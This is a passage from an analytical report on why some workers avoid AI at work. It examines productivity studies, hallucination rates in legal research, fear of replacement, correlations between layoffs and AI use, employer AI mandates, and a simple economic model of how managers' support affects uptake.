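The weak results for office staff are surprising, because clerical jobs usually rank near the top for exposure. The reason may be that the tasks AI does easily in these jobs, such as updating a record or answering a routine question, were already quick. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues counted working time instead of tasks, 11 of the 25 most exposed occupations dropped off the list, and nine of those were clerical or customer service jobs.

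People who use AI for more purposes are more likely to say it has had a positive effect on their productivity. In May, 45% of those with one or two uses said so, compared with 66% of those with three or four, 78% with five or six, and 90% with seven or more.

A non-user who found seven uses for AI would not necessarily have a 90% chance of benefiting, because people who get good results from AI look for more ways to use it, and people who don't tend to stop. This is called self-selection. Suppose 100 workers try AI and it helps 60 of them. Of those 60, 55 keep using it, along with 10 of the other 40. A survey of the remaining 65 users would find that AI helps about 85% of them, although it helped only 60% of those who tried it. Kemp gives a similar warning and adds that some jobs offer more opportunities to use AI.

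The comparison between service workers and managers has the same problem. The 45% covers only service workers who use AI, and they probably have more use for it than colleagues who don't use it. For a non-user in a service job, the chance of benefiting could well be lower.

Individual workers' gains from AI may also do little to raise their employer's productivity. Kemp cites studies in which chief executives of companies in four countries reported that AI had hardly affected productivity over the previous three years.

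### What experiments find

Experiments avoid self-selection by deciding at random who gets AI. One of the largest, *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), followed 7,137 office workers for six months. Half of them received an AI tool built into the software they already used for email, documents and meetings. Those who used it in more than half of the weeks spent 3.6 fewer hours a week on email, a 31% reduction. Across everyone who received the tool, including people who ignored it, the reduction was 1.3 hours.

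An employer can expect the 1.3-hour saving from handing out licences. The 3.6-hour saving applies to people who took to the tool, so a reluctant worker might save less. The tool mainly changed what workers could change on their own, rather than work that required coordination with colleagues.

Other experiments suggest that the gains depend on the person and the task. *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026) tested AI that turns written instructions into product designs. Managers saved time on the simpler tasks, while professional designers saved time only on the most complex one. This result fits Thuy Pisone's preference for making her own slides.

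AI can also improve the work itself, especially for people with less education. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports an online experiment in which 1,174 adults solved a business problem with or without an AI assistant. The assistant narrowed the performance gap between education groups. Participants who relied on it heavily did well even if they made little effort. But in a later exercise without AI, heavy users did much better only if they had also worked hard on the first task. People who refuse AI to stay sharp therefore have a point, although working hard while using it may also keep them sharp.

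The best-known negative result comes from METR, a research group that tests what AI models can do. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) gave 16 programmers a total of 246 tasks on software they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly chose the tasks on which AI was allowed. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, but believed afterwards that it had cut their time by 20%.

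If experienced programmers can be this wrong about their own speed, Gallup's 65% may be too high, even though the respondents answered in good faith. METR (2026) still considers surveys useful, but warns that people struggle to answer complicated numerical questions accurately. Gallup's respondents had a simpler task, since they only had to say whether the effect was positive or negative, but the programmers in the trial got that wrong too.

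Later tools seem to have done better. In a follow-up, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task time by 18% for programmers from the first trial (with a confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more) and by 4% for new recruits (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect. METR thinks the true saving could be much larger, since the programmers and tasks that stood to gain most may be missing from the experiment.

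Studies of whole workforces find modest time savings. A study of 25,000 workers in Denmark, all in jobs well suited to AI, found that users saved about 3% of their time (Workplace Insight, *Meh. Generative AI in the workplace is delivering modest returns*). AI also created new tasks, which often cancelled out the time saved (Tech.co, *Study*). In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, Suh and Oh (2026) surveyed Korean workers and found that AI reduced working time by 3.8%, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. The time saved was almost unrelated to gains in output, because workers mostly took it as leisure during the working day.

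That last finding would disappoint an employer, but it is a good reason for a worker to use AI. It also suggests that the average non-user is giving up an hour or two a week, which someone with an ethical objection might consider a small loss.

### Who checks the work?

Checking what AI wrote can use up the time it saved. According to *AI-driven Software Development* (2026), METR's researchers attributed the slowdown in their first trial partly to the time programmers spent reviewing and correcting AI's suggestions.

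The checking may also fall to someone other than the person using AI. *Vibe Coding* (2026) describes data from the company Faros AI on 22,000 software developers in 4,000 teams. Individual developers were still getting more done with AI in May 2026, but the time spent reviewing code, the number of bugs per developer and the number of failures per change had all grown several times faster than those gains. A developer could truthfully tell Gallup that AI has made them more productive even if the colleague who reviews their code has more work as a result.

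### Elizabeth Bloch and made-up answers

Elizabeth Bloch, the Louisiana lawyer who uses ChatGPT to make angry letters more diplomatic, has also tried AI for legal research. She told the AP that it tends to make up information, even in tools designed for legal work. She also worries that lawyers who were already bad at finding and citing cases will use AI badly, and that judges will punish them for false citations.

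Bloch's two tasks differ in how hard they are to check. She can see at a glance whether a letter is polite, but a made-up case can look just like a real one, so she has to look up each case herself.

Suppose a legal memo with 12 citations takes a lawyer three hours to write by hand. AI drafts it in ten minutes, and she spends ten minutes checking each citation. The memo then takes two hours and ten minutes, which saves her 50 minutes. If one citation is made up and takes half an hour to replace, she saves only 20 minutes. If two are made up, the memo takes ten minutes longer than it would have by hand.

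The lawyer has to spend two hours checking the citations even if they are all real, because she can't know that in advance. A more reliable model would save her that time only if she could safely check less, and she may never be able to, because she has to answer to a judge.

### How often do current models make things up?

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, asks them factual questions about law, health, business and other subjects. It rewards correct answers and penalises wrong ones, but doesn't penalise a model for saying it doesn't know. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers as a share of all the questions the model didn't answer correctly, including those it answered partially or not at all.

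Rates vary widely between leading models. In late 2026 the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. It was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the subject of Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

The rate leaves out every question a model got right, so a rate of 59% doesn't mean that 59% of its answers are wrong, and a model that knows a great deal can still have a high rate. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly, but its overall score of 46 implies that it got about 22% wrong, which would put its rate near 70%. By the same arithmetic, Gemini 4 Carbon answered about 59% correctly and got 5% wrong. Carbon would probably be the safer choice for legal research, since a lawyer who gets no answer knows to look elsewhere.

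The hallucination rate also depends heavily on the test. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's figure for GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version, was between 2% and 4%. Artificial Analysis, whose questions test what a model remembers, measured 51% for the same model. A legal research tool can instead search a database of real cases, so neither figure shows how often Bloch's tools would mislead her today.

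Artificial Analysis also runs a test of legal work that is closer to her situation. A document gets no credit if it contains a serious made-up claim, even if it meets every other requirement.

### Is an old trial still a good guide?

An employee who gave up on a chatbot in 2024 was using a much weaker tool than those on sale now. Even a trial from 2025 may be out of date. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that when Artificial Analysis launched its test of factual knowledge in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero and the best scored 13. About a year later Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54, although Artificial Analysis had since removed questions that had become too easy.

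Progress is uneven, however. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), the hallucination rate of OpenAI's models fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, but was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The test changed between the last two results, so they may not be fully comparable. The newest model is not always the most reliable, and an employer may not provide it anyway.

Some of the people who told Gallup they had tried AI without success would therefore probably get a better result today, though Gallup's published results don't show when they tried it. They could repeat the task that went badly and time it, including how long they spend checking the output. The tool may also have been the problem. In 2025, Gallup found that only 16% of AI users strongly agreed that the AI tools their employer provided were useful for their work, and that employees most often named an unclear purpose or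 benefit as the obstacle to adopting AI.

Better models still won't help with every job. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) puts tasks that need a lot of physical handling, special equipment or personal contact in the lowest band of its rating scale, where a text-only model saves no more than 10% of the time. If a chatbot did all of a forest worker's exposed tasks instantly and without mistakes, it would save 17 minutes a day. A restaurant host needs software that can access the waiting list, which a better chatbot alone would not provide.

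Robots could eventually change this. Artificial Analysis has begun to test how well language models understand, plan and act in the physical world, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 79 on an early version of the test. But employers would have to buy robots separately from a chatbot licence, and until they do, the forest worker who says AI can't help is mostly right.

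## Does fear of being replaced keep workers from using AI, and does staying away protect them?

Fear of replacement probably keeps some workers from using AI, but it is unlikely to be the main reason, because the people who use AI most are also the most afraid of losing their jobs to it. Little evidence suggests that avoiding AI protects anyone's job. Gallup found that people who had lost their jobs were less likely to have used AI than people who were still employed, although much of that difference may come from how Gallup compared the two groups.

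### How often non-users give this reason

Jones lists fear of replacement among non-users' reasons, and O'Brien and Sanders say it mattered less than the others. Only 8% to 10% of US employees have AI at work and don't use it. If no more than two in ten of them gave this reason, as the order of the AP story suggests, those who did are at most about 2% of all US employees.

### How fear could lead to refusal or to use

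Workers who fear being replaced might avoid AI so that they don't help train or justify a replacement. An insurance adjuster who corrects an AI's drafts shows her employer which parts of her job the AI can do, and her corrections may improve the tool. Once it handles most claims without changes, her employer can use that record to justify cutting her job.

*AI使用纳入绩效考核* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, quotes an employee who deliberately leaves an AI's mistakes uncorrected for fear of losing the job once the AI has learned it. The article also says that some employees lost their jobs after helping their company train a reliable AI tool. But the quoted employee's employer requires AI, so the employee uses it badly instead of refusing it, and a survey like Gallup's would count that person as a user.

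One worker's refusal also does little to delay their replacement. If the other nine adjusters in the office correct the AI's drafts, the tool improves anyway. Refusing works better for a worker who knows something nobody else does, such as the only clerk who understands a factory's old ordering system.

Other people may avoid AI because they find it threatening, much as some people put off seeing a doctor about a lump. Someone who never tries a chatbot can go on believing that it couldn't do their job. They would probably give a pollster a different reason, such as that AI isn't useful in their work.

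Fear can also make people use AI more, because they want to keep up. Scott Segal, the Virginia social worker who uses AI and expects it to replace him, told the AP that he is "planning ahead". If he loses his job, he wants to start a service that escorts patients between medical appointments, which he thinks robots won't be able to do for another 10 or 15 years. He also asks chatbots how to save for retirement.

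The best evidence that thinking about job losses can reduce enthusiasm for AI comes from *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, which reports an experiment with 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain. Each manager watched a video on AI's benefits for productivity, its potential to displace workers, or an unrelated topic. The video on displacement reduced managers' intentions to adopt and promote AI by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. The average manager who saw it became about as keen on AI as someone in the bottom third of the comparison group.

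That is a large effect for one video, but it is on managers' intentions rather than their actions. The managers were also thinking about AI in their workplace and may have worried more about their staff's jobs than their own. Refusing AI for other people's sake is an ethical objection, which Gallup lists separately.

### How many workers expect to lose their jobs

In February 2026, 18% of US employees thought it very or somewhat likely that new technology, automation, robots or AI would eliminate their job within five years, up from 15% in 2025. Kemp reports that the share was 23% in organisations adopting AI, which implies about 15% in all others. It was nearly a third in finance and insurance, according to People Managing People, a trade website for managers.

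Employees of organisations that have adopted AI have some grounds for concern. Kemp found that 23% of them said their employer was cutting staff, compared with 16% of employees elsewhere, though they were also more likely to say it was hiring (34% compared with 28%). But in organisations with at least 10,000 employees, more employees of AI adopters reported cuts (33%) than growth (30%), while in the others 23% reported cuts and 36% reported growth.

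Gallup also asks a question that is easy to confuse with this one: whether workers worry that technology will make their job obsolete. In August 2026, 27% said yes, up seven points in a year (Saad, 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*). People can worry about something they think is unlikely, so the 27% does not mean that fear of displacement jumped from 18% in six months.

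| Year | Think it likely that technology will eliminate their job within five years | Worry that technology will make their job obsolete |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 13% | – |
| 2021 | – | 15% |
| 2023 | 14% | 22% |
| 2025 | 15% | 20% |
| 2026 | 18% (February) | 27% (August) |

The second question also comes from a much smaller poll. Gallup (2026) interviewed 1,200 adults by telephone, of whom 507 had jobs. The 27% has a margin of error of about five points, judging from the margin Gallup gives for the full sample. If the previous year's sample was about as large, the seven-point rise has a margin of about seven points, so the true rise could be much smaller. The longer trend is clearer, because the share stayed between 13% and 17% from 2017 to 2021, according to Gallup's *More U.S. Workers Fear Technology Making Their Jobs Obsolete*.

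Americans are more pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs in general than on their own. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* reports that 71% of adults in June 2026 expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the country over the next 20 years, up from 64% two years earlier. But in a March 2026 Fox News poll, about seven in ten employed voters were not very or not at all concerned that AI could eliminate their current job.

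### Why frequent users are more afraid

Fear does not seem to be the main thing keeping people away from AI, because the people who avoid it are not the most afraid. Frequent users are more than twice as likely as infrequent users to think it "very likely" that they will lose their jobs, according to *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do*, a Gallup article by Makridis based on surveys between 2023 and early 2026. The gap was widest in 2024, at 6.7 percentage points. Only 3% or 4% of all workers think losing their job is very likely.

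The gap remains when the "somewhat likely" answers are included. In the full paper, *The Sum of All (Workplace) Fears*, Makridis (2026) estimates that the share of workers who think their job is at risk is 3 to 12.9 percentage points higher among frequent AI users, depending on which other factors are held constant. The link is weaker among workers who feel their organisation supports them.

In a separate survey for *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) asked American workers to estimate the chance that they would lose their job to generative AI within two years. The average estimate was 25% among workers who use AI at work and 18% among those who don't. Among non-users, 53% put the chance below 5%, compared with 40% of users. The economists began asking non-users this question only in March 2026, so the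 comparison depends on one round of the survey.

These averages are not shares of workers. They are probably too high as forecasts, because the average for all workers was 20%, and Americans in other surveys put their chance of losing a job for any reason at about the same level.

One likely explanation for the pattern is that using AI teaches people what it can do. Hartley and colleagues found that people's estimates of the risk were 3.2 points higher for every extra ten hours a week they used AI, even among people of similar backgrounds in the same broad occupation. More fearful users were also more likely to use AI for programming or mathematics, while less fearful users more often used it for writing. A programmer learns more about how much of their job AI can do by watching it write a working program than by using it to polish emails.

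A trial at a US state's transport department had a similar result. *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (2026) reports that after staff had used AI, they were less concerned about accuracy and privacy but more concerned about jobs and skills. The study put jobs and skills in one category, so some of the increase may be worry about losing skills rather than losing jobs. News about AI during the trial could also have affected the results.

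The other explanation is that AI is most useful in the jobs it threatens most. This could hide a real effect of fear. For example, a company might have 100 programmers, 30 of whom fear being replaced, and 100 warehouse packers, 5 of whom do.

| | AI users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers | 90, of whom 24 are afraid | 10, of whom 6 are afraid |
| Packers | 20, of whom 1 is afraid | 80, of whom 4 are afraid |
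| Whole company | 110, of whom 25 are afraid (23%) | 90, of whom 10 are afraid (11%) |

Across the company, AI users are twice as likely as non-users to be afraid. But fear matters among the programmers: 20% of those who are afraid refuse to use AI, compared with about 6% (4 of 70) of those who aren't. The company-wide figure obscures this because it includes the packers, most of whom have no use for AI and little reason to fear it.

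Hartley and colleagues' within-occupation result doesn't rule out that fear keeps some workers from ever starting to use AI, because it compares only people who already use it, for different numbers of hours. A better test would compare users and non-users in the same job at employers that provide AI.

The pattern may not hold everywhere. *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026) found that, among Kenyan freelancers who find work through online platforms, those who used AI least worried about it most. The paper explains that people are more uncertain when they are unfamiliar with AI and have difficulty using it well. Freelancers who compete for each task may also have more to fear from rivals who use AI than American employees do.

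So fear of being replaced is a poor explanation for non-use in general, but it could explain why a particular worker doesn't use AI. Workers can also respond to that fear in other ways, such as looking for another job. Makridis found that when workers came to think their job was at risk, they were 4.1 percentage points more likely to be actively looking for another one than when they had no such concern.

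### Did people who avoided AI lose their jobs more often?

James and Pendell's *U.S. Workers Continue to Report Downsizing* uses Gallup's same February survey to compare people who had lost their jobs with people who still had one. The survey included 660 people who were unemployed because their employer had eliminated their job, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Tech workers who don't embrace AI face triple the layoff risk*. Of the laid-off workers, 62% had been non-users of AI in their last job, compared with 50% of employed workers.

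Gallup then used a statistical model to estimate the probability of having been laid off. In technology, the estimate was 18% for people who had used AI less than monthly and 6% for those who had used it at least monthly. NDTV's *Tech Workers Who Don’t Use AI Regularly Face Triple The Layoff Risk* reports that the figures were 5% and 3% in the rest of the workforce.

The gap in technology is large, but it is based on few people. About 13% of the 660 laid-off workers, or roughly 86, came from that industry. Outside technology, the difference is two percentage points.

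None of these figures measures refusal alone, because Gallup's comparison groups people who refused to use an AI tool they had with the much larger number whose employers had not adopted AI.

### Would using AI have saved them?

James and Pendell say that the link holds after accounting for age, education, industry and time since the layoff. These controls rule out some simple explanations, for example that older workers both use AI less and lose their jobs more often. The controls don't include job performance, seniority or exact role.

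Job performance is probably the most important factor the survey doesn't measure. Managers usually know who their best people are. A conscientious employee may be among the first to try a new tool and among the last to be dismissed, even if using the tool does nothing to protect their job.

Role matters too, because people in the same industry do different work. A software company employs programmers, who use AI constantly, and conference organisers, who may use it much less. If the company closes the conference team to save money, the data will show a link between layoffs and low AI use, even though nobody considered AI when making the cuts.

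Seniority is a less convincing explanation for the overall gap. Senior people use AI more, but Gallup found that laid-off workers had held much the same mix of positions as employed workers, with managers making up 11% of one group and 9% of the other. That comparison covers all industries, so seniority could still matter within technology.

The link between not using AI and losing a job might have been stronger if Gallup had accounted for some other factors. People who had worked entirely from home were 25% of the laid-off but 13% of the employed, and jobs that can be done remotely tend to involve more AI use. Employees of organisations that have adopted AI also report more staff cuts.

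Timing is a more serious problem, because employed workers described their AI use in February 2026, while laid-off workers had to remember a job they had lost earlier. Most had lost it within the previous year, but one in five had lost it before that. AI was less common then. The table adds Gallup's August 2025 figures for employed workers to the comparison and gives the laid-off workers' full answers from Fox Business' *Workers who don't use AI more likely to be laid off*.

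| AI use | Laid-off workers, in their last job | Employed, February 2026 | Employed, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-users | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Infrequent users | 16% | 22% | 22% |
| Frequent users | 22% | 28% | 23% |

The 12-point gap in non-use shrinks to seven points against the August figures, and the gap in frequent use almost disappears. About 61% of workers were non-users around the second quarter of 2025, nearly the same share as among the laid-off. Gallup adjusted for the time since the layoff, presumably to deal with this, but someone who still has a job has no layoff date, and James and Pendell do not explain how the adjustment works. Some answers could also be wrong, because a person who used a chatbot a few times in 2024 may have forgotten, and someone looking for work may prefer to say they used AI.

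The analysis also misses people who lost a job and quickly found another, because Gallup asked only those who were still unemployed. Suppose 20 of every 100 technology workers lost their jobs, both among those who used AI and among those who didn't. If 14 of the 20 AI users had found new jobs by February but only 2 of the 20 others had, 6 users and 18 others would still be unemployed. Those figures would match Gallup's 6% and 18%, even though using AI had not protected anyone from a layoff. Using AI might still have helped people get hired, since some employers now screen applicants for AI skills.

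A coming layoff could also be the reason a worker doesn't use AI, rather than the result. A company that plans to close an office has little reason to buy AI licences for the staff there, and an employee who expects to be gone by summer has little reason to learn a new tool.

Gallup could test most of this with its own panel, because it surveys the same people repeatedly. It could take everyone who had a job in, say, August 2025, group them by how much they used AI then, and count how many in each group had lost their job by February. That would remove the memory problem and most of the timing problem, but it wouldn't account for the difference between good and bad performers.

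### Was AI behind the layoffs?

When Gallup asked the laid-off workers why they had lost their jobs, only 1% named AI or automation as the main cause, while 15% mentioned restructuring or downsizing and 3% said their role had been eliminated. But in one month of 2026, AI was the reason companies gave most often for job cuts, according to figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas quoted in The Spokesman-Review. It accounted for about 40% of announcements.

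Workers may not know the real reason they lost their jobs, and "restructuring" can include replacing people with software. But companies may exaggerate AI's role, since AI sounds better to investors than falling sales. The two figures also count different job losses, because many of Gallup's respondents had lost their jobs months earlier, and large firms that announce layoffs don't represent every employer.

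Hartley and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of AI on job advertisements or job losses in the occupations most exposed to it. Their estimates are precise enough to rule out very large losses, but not small ones or losses limited to a few companies. So, at least up to the time of their study, most workers who feared AI feared something that had not yet happened on a large scale.

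If few people have lost their jobs to AI so far, refusing to use it can't have saved many jobs, which makes it harder to argue that refusing protects workers.

### Employers who require AI or count it in reviews

Some employers measure AI use, which gives their workers a more immediate reason to use it. Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026) quotes a Washington Post report that some employers require staff to spend a set amount of time on AI platforms or to use a set number of tokens, the small pieces of text that AI companies count to measure and charge for use. The consulting firm Accenture has tied eligibility for promotion to AI use, according to a *Financial Times* report that Huxiu cites.

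Such targets encourage waste. Huxiu reports that when Meta employees were ranked by the tokens they used, programmers used up tokens just to raise their rank. The ranking came down after two days, but the company kept counting tokens. At an internet company in Shenzhen, programmers must have AI write more than 80% of their code or risk a worse quarterly rating. They regularly post screenshots to complain that the system has counted AI-written code as their own.

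Jim Harter, Gallup's chief scientist for workplace management, considers it an open question whether employers keep workers who use AI because those workers get more done or because managers look at how often people use the tools. "The real bottom line is: Are they more productive?" he told Bloomberg, in a story The Spokesman-Review carried. He advises against tying performance reviews to AI use, because employees may overuse the tools to game the system.

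The risk of refusing AI depends partly on how employers evaluate workers. An excellent editor who works without AI has little to worry about if employers judge results, but if they count prompts, the editor could lose a promotion to a colleague who often uses a chatbot for minor tasks such as finding synonyms.

Harter's alternative can be hard to apply. Output is easy to count in a call centre but not in a legal department, and the programmers in METR's trial couldn't tell whether AI had made them faster or slower. Stoller (2026) reports in *Why one company won't reward workers for the time AI saves them* that Mimecast, a cybersecurity firm, grades employees on AI but gives no credit for the most obvious measure, time saved.

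Employees may not know their employer expects them to use AI. In *'It basically underlies everything we do in HR'*, Dobson (2026) describes a report which found that half of the companies that had added AI requirements to non-technical jobs never formally told their employees. Someone in such a job could refuse to use AI without realising that it might count against them.

Requiring workers to use AI can also strengthen the fear behind some refusals. Hartley and colleagues note that as more annual reviews consider AI adoption, this has led to concerns that companies are asking workers to train their replacements. If an adjuster already suspects this, a target for how many drafts she must correct is unlikely to reassure her. She may meet the target but leave the mistakes in, like the employee in Huxiu's article.

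The pressure to use AI as much as possible may ease, if only because of cost. By July 2026 some companies were rethinking their incentives as the tools became more expensive, according to The Irish Times' *Companies rethinking approach of pushing staff to just use AI more* (2026). An employer that pays by the token has a reason to care whether each use is worth the money, so a worker who uses AI only where it helps should have less to fear from a review.

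## Do training and managers' support turn non-users into users?

About two in ten non-users who have AI at work told Gallup that they don't feel prepared to use it effectively. Training is the obvious way to help them, but they are only about 2% of all US employees, or perhaps 3 million people. About twice as many non-users doubt that AI can help with their work (39%) or oppose it on ethical grounds (43%), and a course on writing prompts doesn't address either objection. Some of the doubters might start using AI if their managers supported it. Employees with supportive managers use AI much more, but there is little evidence on whether the support gets non-users to start.

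### Who wants training?

Many workers would like AI training but don't get it. *Use of Gen AI in the Workplace and the Value of Access* (2026), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, reports a national survey from November 2025. About 38% of employed people said training in AI tools was important to them, but only 15.9% said their employer offered any.

Around 60% did not think AI training was important. Of these people, 48.5% said they did not expect to use AI in their job, 21.1% did not think AI would change their industry, and 19.6% thought nobody needed training to use AI or would benefit from it.

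The researchers also asked workers without training how much of their salary they would give up for an identical job that offered a lot of training. About 61% would give up nothing. The average was 11.4% of salary, because about one in five would give up more than a tenth. Respondents did not have to act on their answers, and it is hard to believe that many would really take such a pay cut for a course. Workers who already had access to training wanted an average raise of 24.2% to do without it. They may dislike losing something they have, or employers may offer training mainly in jobs where AI is useful.

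People without a college degree were among those who would pay the most for training. They use AI less than graduates and are less likely to be offered training, so some of the demand comes from workers whom employers have overlooked.

### Gallup's comparisons

Kemp compares employees who strongly agree with a statement about their workplace with those who don't. All of them work where AI is available, and the figures are the percentage of each group that uses it frequently.

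| Statement | Strongly agree | Do not strongly agree | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI integrates well with our systems and processes | 88% | 55% | 33 |
| My manager actively supports using AI | 78% | 44% | 34 |
| My organisation supports experimenting with AI | 72% | 44% | 28 |

Workers whose employers have clear AI policies also use AI more often, though the gap is smaller. Kemp writes that managers' support plays a critical role "in driving employees' decisions to use AI", but a comparison like this can't establish that the support causes the use.

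People who use AI are more likely to notice support for it. An accountant who uses a chatbot every morning will probably read her manager's email of AI tips, while a colleague who doesn't use AI deletes it and later tells Gallup that the manager does nothing. Managers also support AI where it is useful. The head of a marketing team has far more reason to encourage it than the head of a bus depot, but the marketing staff would use AI more than the depot staff even if their manager never mentioned it.

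The comparisons also cover only frequent use, so much of the gap may come from infrequent users who became frequent ones. Gallup's late-2025 figures on total use are more relevant to non-users. In private companies that had adopted AI, 6% of employees with supportive managers were non-users, compared with 24% of those with little support.

Support may explain some of that difference, but probably not all of it. Imagine 100 employees with little support, 24 of whom are non-users. If 43% of the 24 are ethically opposed, about 10 object to AI on ethical grounds and 14 do not. To reduce the number of non-users to 6, a supportive manager would have to persuade all 14 of those without ethical objections to use AI, including anyone whose job has no use for it, and four of the objectors.

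Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, found a similar pattern in Denmark. In late 2024, they surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations well suited to AI, such as accounting and journalism. Where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, about 40% of workers had used one for work. Where employers encouraged use and provided both a tool and training, 93% had, although only 28% used one daily. This is also an association, but the workers had similar jobs, so differences in the type of work can't explain much of it.

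### A model of the worker's choice

Makridis, whose panel study also supplied the rates at which workers start and stop using AI, sets out a simple model of how an employer affects that choice. A worker chooses *a*, the share of tasks to do with AI, from 0 (none) to 1 (all), so as to make this as large as possible:

a·B(E,S) − c(a;θ)

B, the benefit per task, depends on E and S. E covers training, integration with existing software and changes to how people work. S is how clearly managers explain what AI is for. E and S reinforce each other, because training helps more when people know which uses the company wants.

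The burden that experimenting and adjusting put on the worker is c. It is zero for someone who doesn't use AI, and each additional bit of use adds more to it than the last. θ is trust, the worker's confidence that an early mistake won't hurt their career. With more trust, additional use adds less to the burden.

To see when the best choice is zero, consider a worker deciding whether to use AI for the first small part of the job. Doing so brings a benefit at the rate B and a cost at the rate c′(0;θ), the marginal cost of starting. If the benefit is no greater than that cost, the worker shouldn't start. Going further wouldn't help, because the marginal cost only rises while the benefit per task stays the same. So non-use is the best choice when:

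B(E,S) ≤ c′(0;θ)

In Makridis's worked example, the cost of using AI at level a is a²/2θ, and the best choice is a = θB, up to a maximum of 1, where B is the benefit. The marginal cost of starting is zero, so anyone who benefits from AI at all uses it at least a little. This implies that non-users would get no benefit from AI, which can't be right for most of them, since even a forest worker has about 17 minutes of work a day that AI could speed up.

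Adding a starting cost, k, fixes this. It could stand for the nuisance of opening another program and explaining the task to it. The total cost becomes ka + a²/2θ, and the best choice of a is θ(B − k), or zero if B ≤ k.

### Adding an ethical cost

Makridis's model doesn't include ethical objections. One way to add them is to include a penalty m for each unit of AI use, which reflects how wrong the worker thinks using AI is. The worker's best amount of AI use then becomes θ(B − k − m), or zero if that is negative.

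The table uses invented numbers. The effort of starting is 0.2 for everyone. Support raises trust from 0.5 to 1 and raises the benefit from 0.1 to 0.6 for workers whose tasks suit AI. The benefit for the last worker is zero whatever the employer does.

| Worker | Ethical cost | Tasks done with AI, without support | Tasks done with AI, with support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubter | 0 | 0% | 1 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 40% |
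| Mild objector | 0.1 | 0% | 1 × (0.6 − 0.2 − 0.1) = 30% |
| Firm objector | 0.5 | 0% | 0%, because 0.6 − 0.2 − 0.5 is negative |
| Worker with no use for AI | 0 | 0% | 0%, because 0 − 0.2 is negative |

Without support, all four are non-users, so their answers to a survey of AI use would be the same. Once they get support, the doubter starts using AI because it is now worth the effort. The mild objector starts too, and might then be among the 25% of infrequent users who say they are ethically opposed.

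The firm objector would start using AI only if the benefit rose above 0.7 or the ethical objection fell below 0.4. The employer could perhaps weaken that objection by choosing a tool trained on licensed work. But for some people, no realistic benefit would outweigh their objection to AI.

Trust alone would not persuade the doubter in this example to use AI, because it only multiplies a gain that has to exist already. In practice, trust might also make it easier to start for someone who is afraid of making a mistake in front of the boss.

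### What Makridis measured

Makridis's main estimate is that workers who said their organisation had communicated a clear plan for AI were 27 percentage points more likely to use it frequently than workers who said it had not, with a margin of error of about two points. The estimate adjusts for age, sex, race and education, as well as several other features of the workplace. Of those workplace features, only trust in leaders was still clearly linked to frequent use, and workers with one standard deviation more trust were just 1.6 points more likely to use AI frequently.

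The 27-point gap is between different people, and the sample includes workers whose employers don't have AI. A roofing firm without AI has no AI strategy, and its roofers aren't users, so part of the gap reflects only whether the employer has AI.

College graduates were also about 10 points more likely to report a clear strategy, and the likelihood rose by 4 points with each standard deviation increase in recent meaningful feedback. Makridis infers that employees judge strategy more by how managers talk to them from day to day than by formal announcements. That is plausible, but heavy AI users may also pay more attention when the company talks about AI.

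Makridis follows the same people over time but studies other outcomes. When frequent users reported a clear strategy, their engagement at work was slightly higher, by 0.06 standard deviations, than the separate associations of AI use and strategy with engagement would predict. The same comparison showed no clear benefit for burnout or job satisfaction. Frequent users also reported larger productivity gains when they trusted their leaders more, although this result comes from fewer than 350 survey responses.

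None of this evidence comes from following non-users who get a better manager. Gallup's panel could be used to test this, since Makridis already identifies people who changed employers from sudden drops in their reported job tenure. Among non-users who changed employers, the test would compare whether those who moved to one with a clear AI strategy were more likely to start using AI than the rest.

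Makridis works for Gallup, which sells management advice and so benefits from the conclusion that managers matter. The paper states that it does not claim to have identified causes as a randomised experiment would. Gallup's articles are less careful, and Kemp's ends by offering to help employers move their staff "from AI hesitation to consistent use".

### Can managers calm the fear of being replaced?

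Managers seem to reduce this fear, but mainly among people who already use AI. Makridis reports in Gallup's article on displacement fear that frequent use was less strongly linked to fear among workers who felt respected or cared for. The link was 6.8 points smaller for those who gave the highest rating for respect, and 11.1 points smaller for those who felt their organisation cared about their wellbeing. Both differences held when Makridis tracked the same workers over time.

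Good management made little difference among infrequent users. Respectful managers may therefore help keep worried users from giving up, but there is no sign that they bring in people who avoid AI out of fear. Some managers may not want to promote AI anyway, since a video about job losses made managers in the experiment less keen on it.

### What experiments find

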